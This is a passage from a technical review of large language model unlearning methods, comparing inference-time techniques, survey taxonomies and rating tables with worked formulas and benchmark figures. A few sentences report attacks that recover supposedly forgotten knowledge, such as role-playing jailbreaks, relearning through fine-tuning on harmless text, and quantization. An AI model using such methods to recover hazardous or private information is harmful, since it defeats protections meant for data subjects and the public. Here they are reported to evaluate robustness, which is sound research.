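*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Chris Yuhao Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to imitate a model retrained without the data, by producing wrong or ignorant answers instead of refusing as a filter would. A small classifier reads each prompt and estimates the probability that it concerns the forgotten topic. If the probability is below a threshold, the prompt goes to the model unchanged. Otherwise the software alters one number in each token's embedding, for example by adding random noise, and the model answers the corrupted prompt.

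The strength of the noise, $\sigma$, comes from a search that needs no access to the model's gradients. Let $d(\sigma)$ be the gap between the model's score on forget-set questions and the score expected of a retrained model, which for multiple-choice questions is 25 percent. The developer measures the gap slightly above and slightly below the current strength and estimates the slope:

$$\hat\nabla d = \frac{d(\sigma+\mu) - d(\sigma-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

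Suppose $\sigma = 10$ and $\mu = 1$, and accuracy is 30 percent at strength 11 and 34 percent at strength 9. The gaps are 5 and 9 points, so the slope is $-2$ and the next step increases the noise. For WMDP, the developers ran this search only on Zephyr-7B, using 100 synthetic questions, and applied the result to every other model.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
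|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.2 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| | RMU | 29.7 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| | Corrupted embeddings | 24.7 | 24.4 | 58.9 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | None | 76.2 | 56.9 | 72.8 |
| | RMU | 31.0 | 27.9 | 71.0 |
| | Corrupted embeddings | 25.9 | 25.3 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat (236 billion parameters) | None | 76.5 | 48.9 | 74.7 |
| | Corrupted embeddings | 23.2 | 23.8 | 74.7 |

The MMLU score does not change because the classifier lets ordinary questions through to the original model. The utility score therefore measures how rarely the classifier flags an ordinary question by mistake. The classifier also helps preserve accuracy on closely related subjects. In a test of unlearning MMLU's law questions with Zephyr-7B, accuracy on jurisprudence stayed at 74.1 percent, while RMU lowered it to 37.0 percent.

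On TOFU, the method reached nearly perfect forget quality with no loss of utility on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Phi-1.5. But the developers trained the classifier on the whole forget set, reasoning that it did not need to generalize beyond those questions, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle reworded questions. The WMDP result is better evidence because the developers trained that classifier only on synthetic questions.

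In a copyright test, the developers fine-tuned OLMo-7B on BBC news articles or on the first Harry Potter book, then compared its text with text from the model before fine-tuning. The average gap between the two in similarity to the original passages was 1.5 points for the news articles and 2.1 for the book. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty did better on the book, with a gap of 1.0, but lowered general utility from 52.6 to 47.4.

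Each query needs one extra pass through a small classifier, either RoBERTa or a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The extra computation is the same whether the main model has 7 billion parameters or 236 billion. The method requires feeding embeddings directly into the model, so the company hosting the model can use it, but a customer who can only send prompts cannot.

### At the output scores

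Changing the logits works because a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, train a small assistant model to remember the forget set and to give every token the same probability on other text. At each step they subtract its logits from the main model's:

$$l_f = l - \alpha\, l_a$$

Here $l$ and $l_a$ are the logits of the main model and the assistant, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the forget set is a biography of Isaac Newton, the text so far is "Isaac Newton was a famous", and only three tokens are possible. With invented logits and $\alpha = 1$:

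| Next token | Main model's logit | Probability | Assistant's logit | Difference | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| physicist | 5 | 0.87 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 |
| chemist | 3 | 0.12 | 0 | 3 | 0.79 |
| painter | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |

Each token's probability is $e$ raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these values for all the tokens. After the subtraction, the probability of "physicist" is $e^1/(e^1+e^3+e^1) \approx 0.11$. If the text is about Aristotle, the assistant gives all three tokens the same logit, say 2, so the subtraction lowers every logit by 2 and the probabilities stay the same.

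After unlearning, the model calls Newton a chemist, a fluent but false answer. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, after ten epochs of training the assistant model, the combined system answered that Newton was a fictional character who had never existed. They present this as sensible output, but a living person who had asked for deletion might object to being called fictional.

Reversing the objective avoids the unbounded loss of gradient ascent, because the assistant is trained to predict the forget set well. It also requires less retain data, since the assistant does not have to learn what the main model should keep. Ji and colleagues built the assistant from the first 8 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers and trained only small LoRA matrices, so each epoch took less than a third as long as with NPO.

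Huang and colleagues use two small models instead. Both start as the same model. One stays frozen, and the developer trains the other so that the difference between them steers the large model away from the forget set:

$$l_e = l_M + \alpha\,(l_{M'_o} - l_{M_o})$$

where $l_M$ is the logit of the large model, $l_{M'_o}$ that of the trained small model and $l_{M_o}$ that of the frozen one. If training lowers the small model's logit for "physicist" by 4 and leaves the others unchanged, the result is the same as in the table. The developer can train the small model with gradient ascent or any other unlearning loss, applied to the combined output. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an invented author who writes about geology still does so at $\alpha = 0.5$, writes mythology at $\alpha = 1$, and produces gibberish at $\alpha = 5$.

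Tests of the offset method used Llama-2-13B as the large model and two copies of Llama-2-7B, on the TOFU task of forgetting 5 percent of the invented authors. Each method was tuned until its answers overlapped with the forgotten ones as much as a retrained model's did, about 39 percent. With gradient ascent as the loss, the offset method kept an overlap of 75.0 percent on real authors, compared with 52.3 percent for fine-tuning the large model directly. On the retained invented authors, it did worse than direct fine-tuning, 41.0 percent against 51.2, and both were well below the original model's 96.3.

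Ji and colleagues reran the offset method on Llama-2-7B and found it much weaker than their own method. Each cell gives forget quality, then utility, at the epoch with the best forget quality. The original model's utility was 0.62.

| Method | Forget 1 percent | Forget 5 percent | Forget 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO + retain loss | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.53 |
| Offset, gradient ascent + KL | 0.27 / 0.52 | 0.0001 / 0.00 | 0.000002 / 0.04 |
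| Offset, NPO + KL | 0.41 / 0.43 | $5 \times 10^{-10}$ / 0.59 | 0.00004 / 0.48 |
| Subtracted assistant | 0.99 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.62 |

The rerun used one learning rate for all the rival methods, whereas Huang and colleagues had tuned theirs, so it may understate the offset method's performance. The assistant also depends on extra training data, consisting of paraphrases of the forget set and versions with wrong facts that it is trained not to learn. Without either, forget quality on the 10 percent task fell to $10^{-7}$ and utility to 0.53. The same extra data made the rival methods worse.

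Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on passages from the Harry Potter books for one epoch and then had the model unlearn them. Their method kept average accuracy on six general benchmarks at 66.9 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for NPO with a retain loss. The fine-tuned model reproduced little of the text even before unlearning. Its BLEU score, which measures matching word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 8.0 to 0.7 after unlearning.

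Both methods add computation for every token the model writes. Huang and colleagues' combination has about 27 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, which roughly doubles the work. Adding the same two extra models to a 70-billion-parameter model would increase the work by about 20 percent. Ji and colleagues' assistant adds a quarter as many layers as the main model has, though a provider can run the two in parallel.

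Shankar and colleagues describe inference-time methods as usable on black-box models, whose weights are out of reach, but this holds only for some of them:

| Method | Extra work per query | Access to the main model |
|---|---|---|
| In-context unlearning | One more example in the prompt per deletion, plus two to six correct ones | Prompts |
| Instruction | A sentence or two in the prompt | Prompts |
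| Filter | A second model or a name search checks the question or answer | Prompts |
| Corrupted embeddings | One pass through a small classifier | Embeddings |
| Offset | Two small models run for every token | All output logits |
| Subtracted assistant | An 8-layer model runs for every token | Weights, to build the assistant |

Huang and colleagues note that companies such as OpenAI have begun to restrict access to full logits, which makes their method harder for outsiders to use.

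### Later variants

*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a loop in which a verifier checks the model's draft answer and the model revises it until the answer passes. With Gemma 27B, two or three rounds were enough to hide J. K. Rowling's first novel or her political affiliation, but hiding the publication date of Harry Potter took 21 rounds. Queries about the facts the model knows best take the most computation.

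Two other methods change activations as the model runs. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that its method still works after ten successive deletion requests on TOFU. It also still works after quantization, which stores weights at lower precision and can bring back knowledge that fine-tuning had suppressed. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) adds a gate based on sparse-autoencoder features. Its results suggest that standard benchmarks may not separate the style of a text from the knowledge in it, which would make them easier for any method that only has to recognize forget-set questions.

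### Whether this is unlearning

Sijia Liu and colleagues argue that input-based methods may not produce a genuinely unlearned model and may be less effective at unlearning than methods that change the weights. They compare input-based methods to defenses against adversarial images that had seemed strong because they hid the gradients attackers relied on. Attackers later got around many of those defenses. The survey also cites jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

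Thaker and colleagues reply that fine-tuning is brittle too, and that nobody has shown it to resist recovery better than prompts or filters. The survey reports their finding that guardrails gave results comparable to fine-tuning, but credits it to "Liu et al., 2024", which its own table uses for the paper on corrupted embeddings. For the guardrails, that table lists only the Harry Potter and TOFU experiments and omits WMDP, where they did much worse than RMU. The two camps overlap, since Chris Yuhao Liu is one of the survey's fourteen authors and Sijia Liu helped design the subtracted assistant.

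Ren and colleagues credit these methods with preserving utility and working on black-box models, though they rate their robust forgetting as low.

The argument for filters depends on who holds the weights. If a company hosts the model and users can only send prompts, users learn only what the answers contain, so a filter can hide a fact as well as fine-tuning can. The company can also deploy a filter the day a request arrives, and Thaker and colleagues suggest using one until the model has been fine-tuned. But a filter has to catch every question about the material it is meant to hide. On TOFU's 10 percent task, the GPT-4 filter let through about 31 of 400 answers, from a model that had mostly memorized the originals word for word. Thaker and colleagues also assumed a curious user who asks ordinary questions and never tries to break the filter, so their results do not show whether filters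 withstand jailbreaks.

The comparison with hidden gradients does not settle the matter in favor of Sijia Liu and colleagues either. Dang and colleagues found that RMU, which changes the weights, also defeats attacks by depriving them of a useful gradient.

Inference-time methods make a GDPR deletion request hard to satisfy, even on a hosted model, because the personal data remain in the weights. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that the provider has no unlearned weights to show an auditor, but Thaker and colleagues say that neither fine-tuning nor guardrails has been shown to meet the legal requirements.

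If a company releases a model's weights, inference-time methods offer no protection, because anyone can download the model and run it without the filter, classifier or assistant. Publishing Ji and colleagues' assistant alongside the model would make matters worse, because it is a small model trained to remember what the company wanted to delete. Methods that change the weights can also be undone, though doing so takes data and computing power. Fine-tuning restored the WMDP score of a model treated with RMU's forerunner. Thaker and colleagues note that once a company has released the original weights, no later unlearning can recall them. A company that plans to release its weights therefore has to unlearn before the first release, using a method that changes the weights.

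## How the surveys group the methods

This literature counts both fine-tuning a model until it stops giving an answer and putting a filter in front of it as unlearning. Seven surveys from February 2024 to January 2026 group these methods using at least five different rules. Someone who reads only one survey can easily mistake its rule for a fact about the methods. RMU, for example, is grouped with gradient ascent in one survey and with prompting in another.

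### Sorting by whether the weights change

Yi Xu follows an earlier survey and separates methods that tune the model's parameters from methods that leave them alone. The parameter-tuning side has two branches. Parameter optimization covers further training, including gradient ascent. Parameter merging covers arithmetic on finished weights, and its best-known tool is the task vector. To make one, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material and records how much each weight changed. Subtracting those changes from the original weights gives the unlearned model:

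$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the fine-tuned copy's weights, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the subtraction. If fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.56, the subtraction lowers the original 0.50 to 0.44 when $\lambda = 1$.

The parameter-agnostic side includes only in-context unlearning. Yi Xu warns that its effect may not last beyond a single conversation and that the model still contains the sensitive material.

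Sijia Liu and colleagues divide the methods in nearly the same way, into model-based and input-based. Model-based methods change the weights or the architecture, and input-based methods steer the unchanged model through its prompt. Neither category covers methods that change the output scores, such as the offset method and the subtracted assistant, and the survey's overview table omits both methods. The survey counts Thaker and colleagues' guardrails as input-based, although their TOFU filters checked the model's answers, not its prompts.

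Within the model-based half, Sijia Liu and colleagues describe overlapping families of methods. One is gradient ascent and its variants, another first locates the weights that matter, and a third uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if a training example were missing. A developer can combine all three, and the survey recommends some combinations. The first family is also very broad. It includes the Harry Potter method, which trains the model towards substitute text, while gradient ascent has no such target.

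### Sorting by which part changes

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues further divide the weight-changing methods by how much of the model they change. Global weight modification includes gradient ascent, data sharding and knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. Local weight modification includes retraining part of the model and task vectors, even though subtracting a task vector changes every weight that fine-tuning changed. Architecture modification adds layers or transformations. The fourth group, input/output modification, covers prompts, retrieval and in-context learning.

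The survey classifies that fourth group inconsistently. Its overview uses "machine unlearning" for methods that fine-tune, edit or do arithmetic on the parameters, and treats prompt engineering and output filtering as separate approaches to "digital forgetting". But its taxonomy of unlearning methods includes prompt engineering and output filtering.

Li and colleagues also have four groups, which contain ten classes of method:

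| Group | Classes |
|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Relabeling, gradient ascent, reinforcement learning, preference optimization |
| Localized parameter modification | Representation engineering, locate-then-unlearn |
| Auxiliary models | Contrastive decoding, knowledge distillation, task vectors |
| Input/output-based | Prompts, filters, corrupted embeddings |

The survey separates direct from localized methods by how much of the model they change, but it puts any method that needs a second model in the auxiliary group. The subtracted assistant (the survey's example of contrastive decoding) and the task vector are both in that group because both begin by training a model on the forget set. The task vector produces new weights, while the assistant has to run alongside the original model. Of these two methods, a company that wants to release its weights can use only the task vector.

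The localized methods also depend on an assumption about where models store knowledge. Ren and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions identified by localization. If that holds generally, choosing the location carefully does not improve forgetting, though updating fewer weights still saves computation.

### Sorting by when, how and where

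Qiu and colleagues first group methods by when the developer intervenes. Training-time methods derive from SISA and retrain only the parts of a model that saw the deleted data. In practice, researchers apply them when adapting a base model to a task, not in pretraining. Inference-time methods change the model's input or output, either as text or as numbers (embeddings and logits). Post-training methods include everything else and make up most of the literature.

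The surveys classify post-training methods by how the parameters change and by which parameters change. The change may come from reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. The surveys divide supervised fine-tuning by whether the loss measures the probability of particular text, the model's whole output distribution, or its internal activations. A method may change all the parameters, a chosen subset, or new ones in an added module.

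They use RMU to show why the questions should be separate. Its loss pushes activations towards a random vector, so they discuss it under activation-based losses. It updates three layers that its developers chose by trial, so they also discuss it under parameter selection, as a heuristic choice. They object that Li and colleagues' label, "localized parameter modification", describes only where RMU acts.

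Separating a method's objective from its choice of parameters helps in comparing related methods. Adaptive RMU keeps RMU's way of choosing layers but changes the length of the target. LUNAR changes both, using a region of refusal as its target and updating a particular matrix in the MLP blocks. A hybrid that trained RMU's three layers with the NPO loss would fit both direct fine-tuning and localized modification in Li and colleagues' scheme. Qiu and colleagues could describe it exactly, as a text-based loss with a heuristic choice of layers.

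Qiu and colleagues group the methods that don't fit their other categories as composite approaches, which include parameter arithmetic and sparse autoencoders. They place Farrell and colleagues' method in this group, under post-training, although it leaves the weights unchanged and is therefore an inference-time method by the survey's own rule.

### Sorting by intention

Ren and colleagues argue that grouping methods by technique obscures a more basic difference. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge, or the trace that training left, from the model. Suppression-intended methods are meant only to keep the data out of the model's outputs, though the model may still encode it.

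Their overview has seven kinds of removal-intended method. Six are gradient ascent and its refinements, including NPO, and the seventh is task arithmetic. It sorts the thirteen kinds of suppression-intended method by whether they act on all the parameters, the input, the internal representations or the output.

For eight of the thirteen, suppression follows almost from the definition. Prompts, retrieval, teams of agents, corrupted embeddings, sparse autoencoders, added modules, logit subtraction and token blocking leave the original weights essentially intact, so the knowledge must still be in them. The other five change the weights, and there the label depends on judgment:

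- NPO counts as removal, but training a model to refuse counts as suppression. NPO is the DPO loss without the preferred answer, so dropping the refusal is enough to move a method from suppression to removal.
- The hinge loss that compares the target token with its strongest rival counts as suppression. Like NPO, it is a bounded loss that lowers the probability of the forget-set text.
- Pruning the neurons that matter for the forget set counts as suppression too, although deleting part of a network looks like an attempt at removal.

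It is also unclear whose intention counts. RMU's developers probed the model for leftover knowledge, which suggests they hoped to remove it, though they conceded that RMU might mostly obfuscate it. Ren and colleagues seem to infer intention from how a method works.

LoRA shows how much the classification depends on the implementation. Whatever the loss, Ren and colleagues argue, LoRA freezes the base model and cannot erase what it learned, so NPO with LoRA would count as suppression. A LoRA layer computes

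$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $W_0$ the frozen weight matrix, and $B$ and $A$ the small trained matrices. Anyone who receives $W_0$ and $BA$ separately can drop $BA$ and recover the original model. Qiu and colleagues make the same point about added modules in general. But a developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and release only the sum, and then the recipient has no $W_0$ to go back to. The sum may still contain the knowledge, but that is equally true of weights from full fine-tuning.

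The same survey's formal definition of unlearning does not support the distinction either. Ren and colleagues define the task as finding the output distribution closest to that of a model retrained without the forget set. A wrapper that made a model's answers match the retrained model's on every prompt would satisfy this definition, even though all the knowledge would still be in the weights.

Later in the survey they conclude that gradient-ascent methods, the largest family under the "removal-intended" heading, probably also suppress knowledge rather than remove it. The discussion of how well the surveys' conclusions have held up covers the reasons. "Removal-intended" therefore describes a method's aim and should not be read as evidence that the method removes knowledge.

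### The 2026 successors

Lizzo and Heck group methods by what the developer changes. Data-centric methods alter the training data or the training signal, parameter-centric methods alter the weights, and architecture-centric methods add modules or auxiliary models. Hybrid methods combine these approaches, and a final group contains the remaining methods.

One taxonomy classes gradient ascent and NPO as data-centric because they resemble retraining with a changed objective. Yet gradient ascent leaves the forget-set text unchanged and reverses the sign of the loss. The Harry Potter method, which does rewrite the text, counts as parameter-centric. The overview lists prompt-based methods as hybrid, but the detailed discussion puts them in the last group, for methods that neither fit a family nor combine several.

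In September 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed a framework with five layers instead of a single set of groups: the removal request, the boundary of the system, the location of the target, the intervention, and the claim that the evidence supports. The last two layers separate what a developer did from what the developer can claim to have achieved. The system boundary matters because a company may unlearn a fact from a model's weights while a copy stays in the document store the model searches. Xu and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone cannot establish that information has been removed from such stores, or that its removal will survive later updates.

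### Four methods in seven schemes

The table shows where four methods belong in each scheme. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from the survey's rule rather than stated explicitly.

| Survey | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU | In-context unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Xu | Parameter-tuning | Parameter-tuning* | Parameter-tuning* | Parameter-agnostic |
| Blanco-Justicia and colleagues | Global weight modification | Global weight modification* | Local weight modification* | Input/output modification |
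| Sijia Liu and colleagues | Model-based | Model-based | Model-based* | Input-based |
| Li and colleagues | Direct fine-tuning | Direct fine-tuning | Localized parameter modification | Input/output-based |
| Ren and colleagues | Intended removal | Intended removal | Intended suppression | Intended suppression |
| Qiu and colleagues | Post-training, text-based loss | Post-training, text-based loss | Post-training, activation-based loss and heuristic choice of layers | Inference time, input text |
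| Lizzo and Heck | Data-centric | Data-centric | Parameter-centric* | Hybrid, or other |

All seven schemes put gradient ascent and NPO in the same group and in-context unlearning in a different one. The placement of RMU varies. Only Ren and colleagues put it in the same main group as in-context unlearning because, in their view, neither method is meant to erase anything.

Task vectors would be even harder to place. Yi Xu classifies them as parameter merging, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues as local modification, Li and colleagues as an auxiliary-model method, Ren and colleagues as removal, and Qiu and colleagues as a composite approach.

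### Does a group predict behavior?

All the surveys group gradient ascent with NPO, but the two methods perform differently on TOFU. Lizzo and Heck plot TOFU results for both, which they call data-centric. Gradient ascent stays below their threshold for successful forgetting on all three tasks. NPO passes on all three but loses much of its utility as the forget set grows. A reader who knew only that both methods were data-centric, or that both were direct fine-tuning, would not expect this difference.

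Li and colleagues' ratings of their ten classes show the same pattern. Efficiency ratings match the groups exactly: all four direct fine-tuning classes get "high", both localized classes "medium" and all three auxiliary classes "low". Utility ratings do not match the groups. Within direct fine-tuning, relabeling and gradient ascent get "low", while preference optimization and reinforcement learning get "high". The match on efficiency may partly reflect raters who thought in groups, but it is also expected, because a method's code determines both whether it needs a second model and most of how much computation it takes.

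The same ratings also don't follow the division between removal and suppression. Preference optimization, which includes NPO, and representation engineering, which includes RMU, both get "medium" for robust forgetting, although Ren and colleagues classify NPO as removal and RMU as suppression.

A method's group mostly predicts who can still access the knowledge and what the developer can guarantee. If a method leaves the weights unchanged, anyone who obtains them also obtains the knowledge. With methods in Qiu and colleagues' training-time group, the developer rebuilds parts of the model without the deleted data, and so can prove the deletion without testing the model's answers.

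None of these schemes bases its main groups on two properties that mattered a great deal in the earlier experiments: whether the forget loss has a lower limit, which separates gradient ascent from NPO, and what the model does when a user asks about the forgotten material. The text-based category of Qiu and colleagues includes three methods that produce very different models from a user's point of view. Gradient ascent can end in gibberish, NPO tends to produce fluent falsehoods, and training on substitute responses gives the developer's chosen answer. Yuan and colleagues' division into targeted and untargeted unlearning captures some of these differences, and Ren and colleagues capture a little more by separating training on refusals from training on incorrect labels.

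### Which scheme suits which reader

Qiu and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for developers choosing or designing a method. It starts with whether the model is already trained and whether the developer can change its weights. It then separates the choice of loss from the choice of parameters, which developers can make independently of each other.

Yi Xu's two-way division is enough for readers who only want to know whether a method works without access to the model's weights. It is coarse, but few methods are ambiguous under it. Li and colleagues' ten classes work better as an index because the class names are close to the names researchers use for their own methods.

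A lawyer or privacy officer should start with the question that Ren and colleagues ask, rather than their classification of a method. They suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression. Their suggestion about harmful knowledge assumes that the company keeps the model's weights private. To handle a deletion request, the officer needs to know what evidence of removal the developer has, and the label "removal-intended" is not evidence. The framework of Xu and colleagues suits lawyers and privacy officers better because it gives the claim its own layer. It also suits companies whose models draw on document stores, memories and agents.

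## How the surveys rate the methods

Few of the surveys rank the methods outright. Sijia Liu and colleagues list what each study tried to unlearn, how, and what its developers tested in a 21-entry table without scores. The five tables in the survey by Qiu and colleagues cover parameter selection, inference-time methods, benchmarks and metrics, but don't score the methods either.

Li and colleagues do give ratings. The May 2025 version of their survey scores ten classes of method on three properties. Here they are in order of utility, and classes with identical ratings share a row:

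| Class | Utility | Robust forgetting | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate-then-unlearn | High | High | Medium |
| Preference optimization; reinforcement learning | High | Medium | High |
| Representation engineering | High | Medium | Medium |
| Input/output-based | High | Low | High |
| Contrastive decoding; knowledge distillation | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Gradient ascent | Low | High | High |
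| Relabeling | Low | Medium | High |
| Task vectors | Low | Medium | Low |

The paragraph accompanying the table sets no thresholds for the three levels. It also describes preference optimization and reinforcement learning as combining high utility with "moderate forgetting and efficiency". The table rates the efficiency of both classes as high, but most readers will take the phrase to mean that it is moderate.

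### What a reader would choose

In the table, preference optimization scores at least as well as six of the other nine classes on all three properties, and better than each of them on at least one. Those six are relabeling, representation engineering, contrastive decoding, task vectors, knowledge distillation and input/output methods. A reader who trusts the table has no reason to pick any of them over preference optimization, which leaves only gradient ascent, reinforcement learning and locate-then-unlearn as alternatives.

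Reinforcement learning and preference optimization have the same three ratings, so the table gives no reason to choose one over the other. Gradient ascent is rated higher than locate-then-unlearn only on efficiency, and much lower on utility. For anyone who needs a working model after unlearning, the choice is between preference optimization, which is rated more efficient, and locate-then-unlearn, which is rated more thorough.

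Such a reader would therefore never use a filter or RMU, the main example of representation engineering. Ruling out filters is a mistake, because a customer who can only send prompts to someone else's model can't run preference optimization, which needs the weights. The table has no column for access to the model. Sijia Liu and colleagues do record it, but in their efficiency column, which lists "black-box access" for in-context unlearning next to entries such as "runtime cost". An access column would give readers a reason to consider input/output methods again. It would also count against those methods, and against contrastive decoding, when a company wants to publish its weights.

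Adding an access column would not strengthen the case for RMU, since RMU also needs the weights. Whether RMU is a good choice depends on what the developer wants the model to forget. RMU's creators tested it on hazardous knowledge from pretraining, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on invented authors that the model had just learned, so the two rows are based on experiments that don't overlap. The rating of task vectors also depends on what the model should forget. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note that subtracting a task vector can't remove a single fact or a specific sequence of words, and suits broad behaviors such as toxicity. A "medium" rating for forgetting would therefore mislead someone who had to delete one phone number.

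### Which studies could support the ratings

Li and colleagues present no experiments of their own, so any evidence for the ratings must come from other people's work. The table doesn't cite a study for any rating, so the reader has to work out which studies support which ratings.

The "low" utility rating for gradient ascent has the firmest support, since Jang et al., Maini et al. and Zhang et al. all found that it damaged utility. The "low" for relabeling is harder to explain. Eldan and Russinovich reported that their Harry Potter method, the best-known example of relabeling, left the model's performance on common benchmarks nearly unchanged. The rating better fits refusal training, which reduced utility to zero in Yuan et al.'s tests on the larger TOFU tasks.

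But Li and colleagues discuss refusals under preference optimization and credit Maini and colleagues with first applying DPO to unlearning. Sijia Liu and colleagues correctly describe the same TOFU baseline as training on refusals purely as positive examples, which makes it a relabeling method by Li and colleagues' own definition. The same experiment could therefore count towards either a row with low utility or a row with high utility.

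The "high" rating for preference optimization also depends on the variant. NPO with a retain loss kept most of the model's utility on TOFU's 5 percent task, while DPO with refusals lost all of it in Yuan and colleagues' tests, even with a retain loss.

Locate-then-unlearn gets "high" too, and one of the main studies behind it is DEPN, by Wu and colleagues. DEPN looks for neurons that help the model produce private information. It raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in a number of steps, such as 20, and at each step calculates how strongly the activation affects the probability of the private text. The sum over the steps is the neuron's score:

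$$\text{score} \approx \frac{a}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\partial p(\text{private text})}{\partial w}\Big|_{w = \frac{j}{m}a}$$

where $w$ is the neuron's activation, $a$ its normal value and $m$ the number of steps. Wu and colleagues then set the activations of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues report that utility drops significantly as the forget set grows, because the method switches off more neurons. Its tests covered only names and phone numbers. "High" may be right for small requests, but the table doesn't mention size.

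**Robust forgetting.** It is unclear what gradient ascent's "high" rating refers to. Jang and colleagues showed that gradient ascent lowers extraction to the level of unseen text, which is strong forgetting under ordinary prompting, but they did not try to recover the text.

The survey's evaluation section describes other researchers' tests of whether unlearned models retain what they were supposed to forget. Lynch and colleagues recovered Harry Potter knowledge by adding some general context about the books to the prompt, and also by using role-playing jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless public text, such as an answer to "What is avian influenza?", and the models relearned harmful knowledge. Jin and colleagues found that many unlearning methods failed against membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data. In another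 study, models that kept 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision showed 83 percent of it when their weights were stored at 4-bit precision.

None of this proves that plain gradient ascent is weak. Lynch and colleagues' Harry Potter model was made by relabeling, not gradient ascent, and the 83 percent applies to methods constrained to preserve utility. A model that gradient ascent has reduced to gibberish may well have nothing left to recover. But a developer who wants a usable model has to add a retain loss, which makes gradient ascent one of the constrained methods. The ratings of "low" for utility and "high" for forgetting describe gradient ascent without a retain loss, which few people would deploy.

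The Harry Potter recoveries bear directly on relabeling, yet relabeling is rated "medium", the same as NPO. Contrastive decoding is also rated "medium" and input/output methods are rated "low", although both leave the original weights unchanged and an operator can switch them off.

The "high" rating for locate-then-unlearn may be based on the claim by Guo and colleagues that their method of choosing weights can lead to robust unlearning. The first version of the survey is less positive about this class. It says that DEPN and WAGLE, another method for finding important weights, make unlearning easier to interpret but lack a rigorous theoretical foundation.

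**Efficiency.** One possible basis for gradient ascent's rating is a study by Yao and colleagues. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a general survey, reports that the study showed gradient-based unlearning can be highly efficient relative to retraining. The same is true of almost every method in the table, so this finding can't explain why one class is rated "high" and another "low".

Sijia Liu and colleagues' table contains few efficiency measurements. Under efficiency, eight of its 21 entries list runtime, two list the kind of access, and eleven have "N/A". The "N/A" entries include NPO, RMU, Thaker and colleagues' guardrails, and Quark, the main reinforcement learning method. These are leading examples of four classes that Li and colleagues rate "high" or "medium". An "N/A" doesn't always mean that no figure exists. The Harry Potter paper is also marked "N/A", although Eldan and Russinovich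 reported about one GPU hour of fine-tuning.

The available figures don't always agree with the ratings. Contrastive decoding is rated "low" for efficiency and preference optimization "high", but Ji and colleagues trained their assistant model for contrastive decoding in less than a third of the time per epoch that NPO, a preference optimization method, needed. The "low" makes sense only if it refers to the extra computation for each answer, but filters and embedding classifiers also add computation to each answer and are rated "high".

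The column seems to mix the computation for unlearning once with the computation for running the model afterwards. Which one matters depends on how much people use the model. Suppose unlearning by fine-tuning takes as much computation as writing 100,000 answers, and an assistant model adds a quarter to the computation for each answer. Without counting its training, the assistant takes less computation than fine-tuning up to 400,000 answers and more after that.

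Qiu and colleagues would probably also rank preference optimization and representation engineering in the opposite order. They argue for working on activations partly because computing a loss at the model's output and backpropagating through every layer is often inefficient. RMU needs less computation per update because training stops at the chosen layer, but finding that layer takes extra runs, which may be why RMU gets only "medium".

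### What changed between versions

The first version of the survey, from early 2025, has a different table. It describes each class's features, representative work and applications, and then has ticks under "challenges to solve", for forget quality, utility and efficiency. A tick could mean that the class still faces the challenge or that it has met it. The paragraph below the table suggests the first reading, since it lists what each class struggles with. It also allows a comparison with the later ratings:

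| Class | Early 2025, in prose | May 2025, ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Preference optimization | Often struggles to preserve utility; needs a retain term or similar | Utility high |
| Reinforcement learning | Often struggles to preserve utility; complex, because it needs a good reward model | Utility high, efficiency high |
| Relabeling, knowledge distillation | Forgotten knowledge returns after a little fine-tuning or through in-context learning | Robust forgetting medium |
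| Representation engineering | More open to attack; fails to erase knowledge robustly | Robust forgetting medium |
| Contrastive decoding | Doesn't truly remove knowledge; slows generation | Robust forgetting medium, efficiency low |
| Input/output-based | Doesn't truly remove knowledge; slows generation | Robust forgetting low, efficiency high |

Within a few months, Li and colleagues moved preference optimization from the struggling group to the top rating for utility and raised reinforcement learning's ratings on two properties. They present no experiments that would justify these changes. Part of the reason may be that they judged methods without a retain loss in the first version and with one in the second, but then gradient ascent should also have moved up, and it is still rated "low". The methods in the last two rows received the same criticisms in the first version and now differ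 on both properties.

The first version also misdescribes how the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is used to measure forgetting. It says the test compares a model's outputs before and after unlearning, with a smaller gap meaning more success. A method that changed nothing would then score perfectly. In TOFU, Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the retrained one, so a small gap does indicate success.

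### Verdicts in prose

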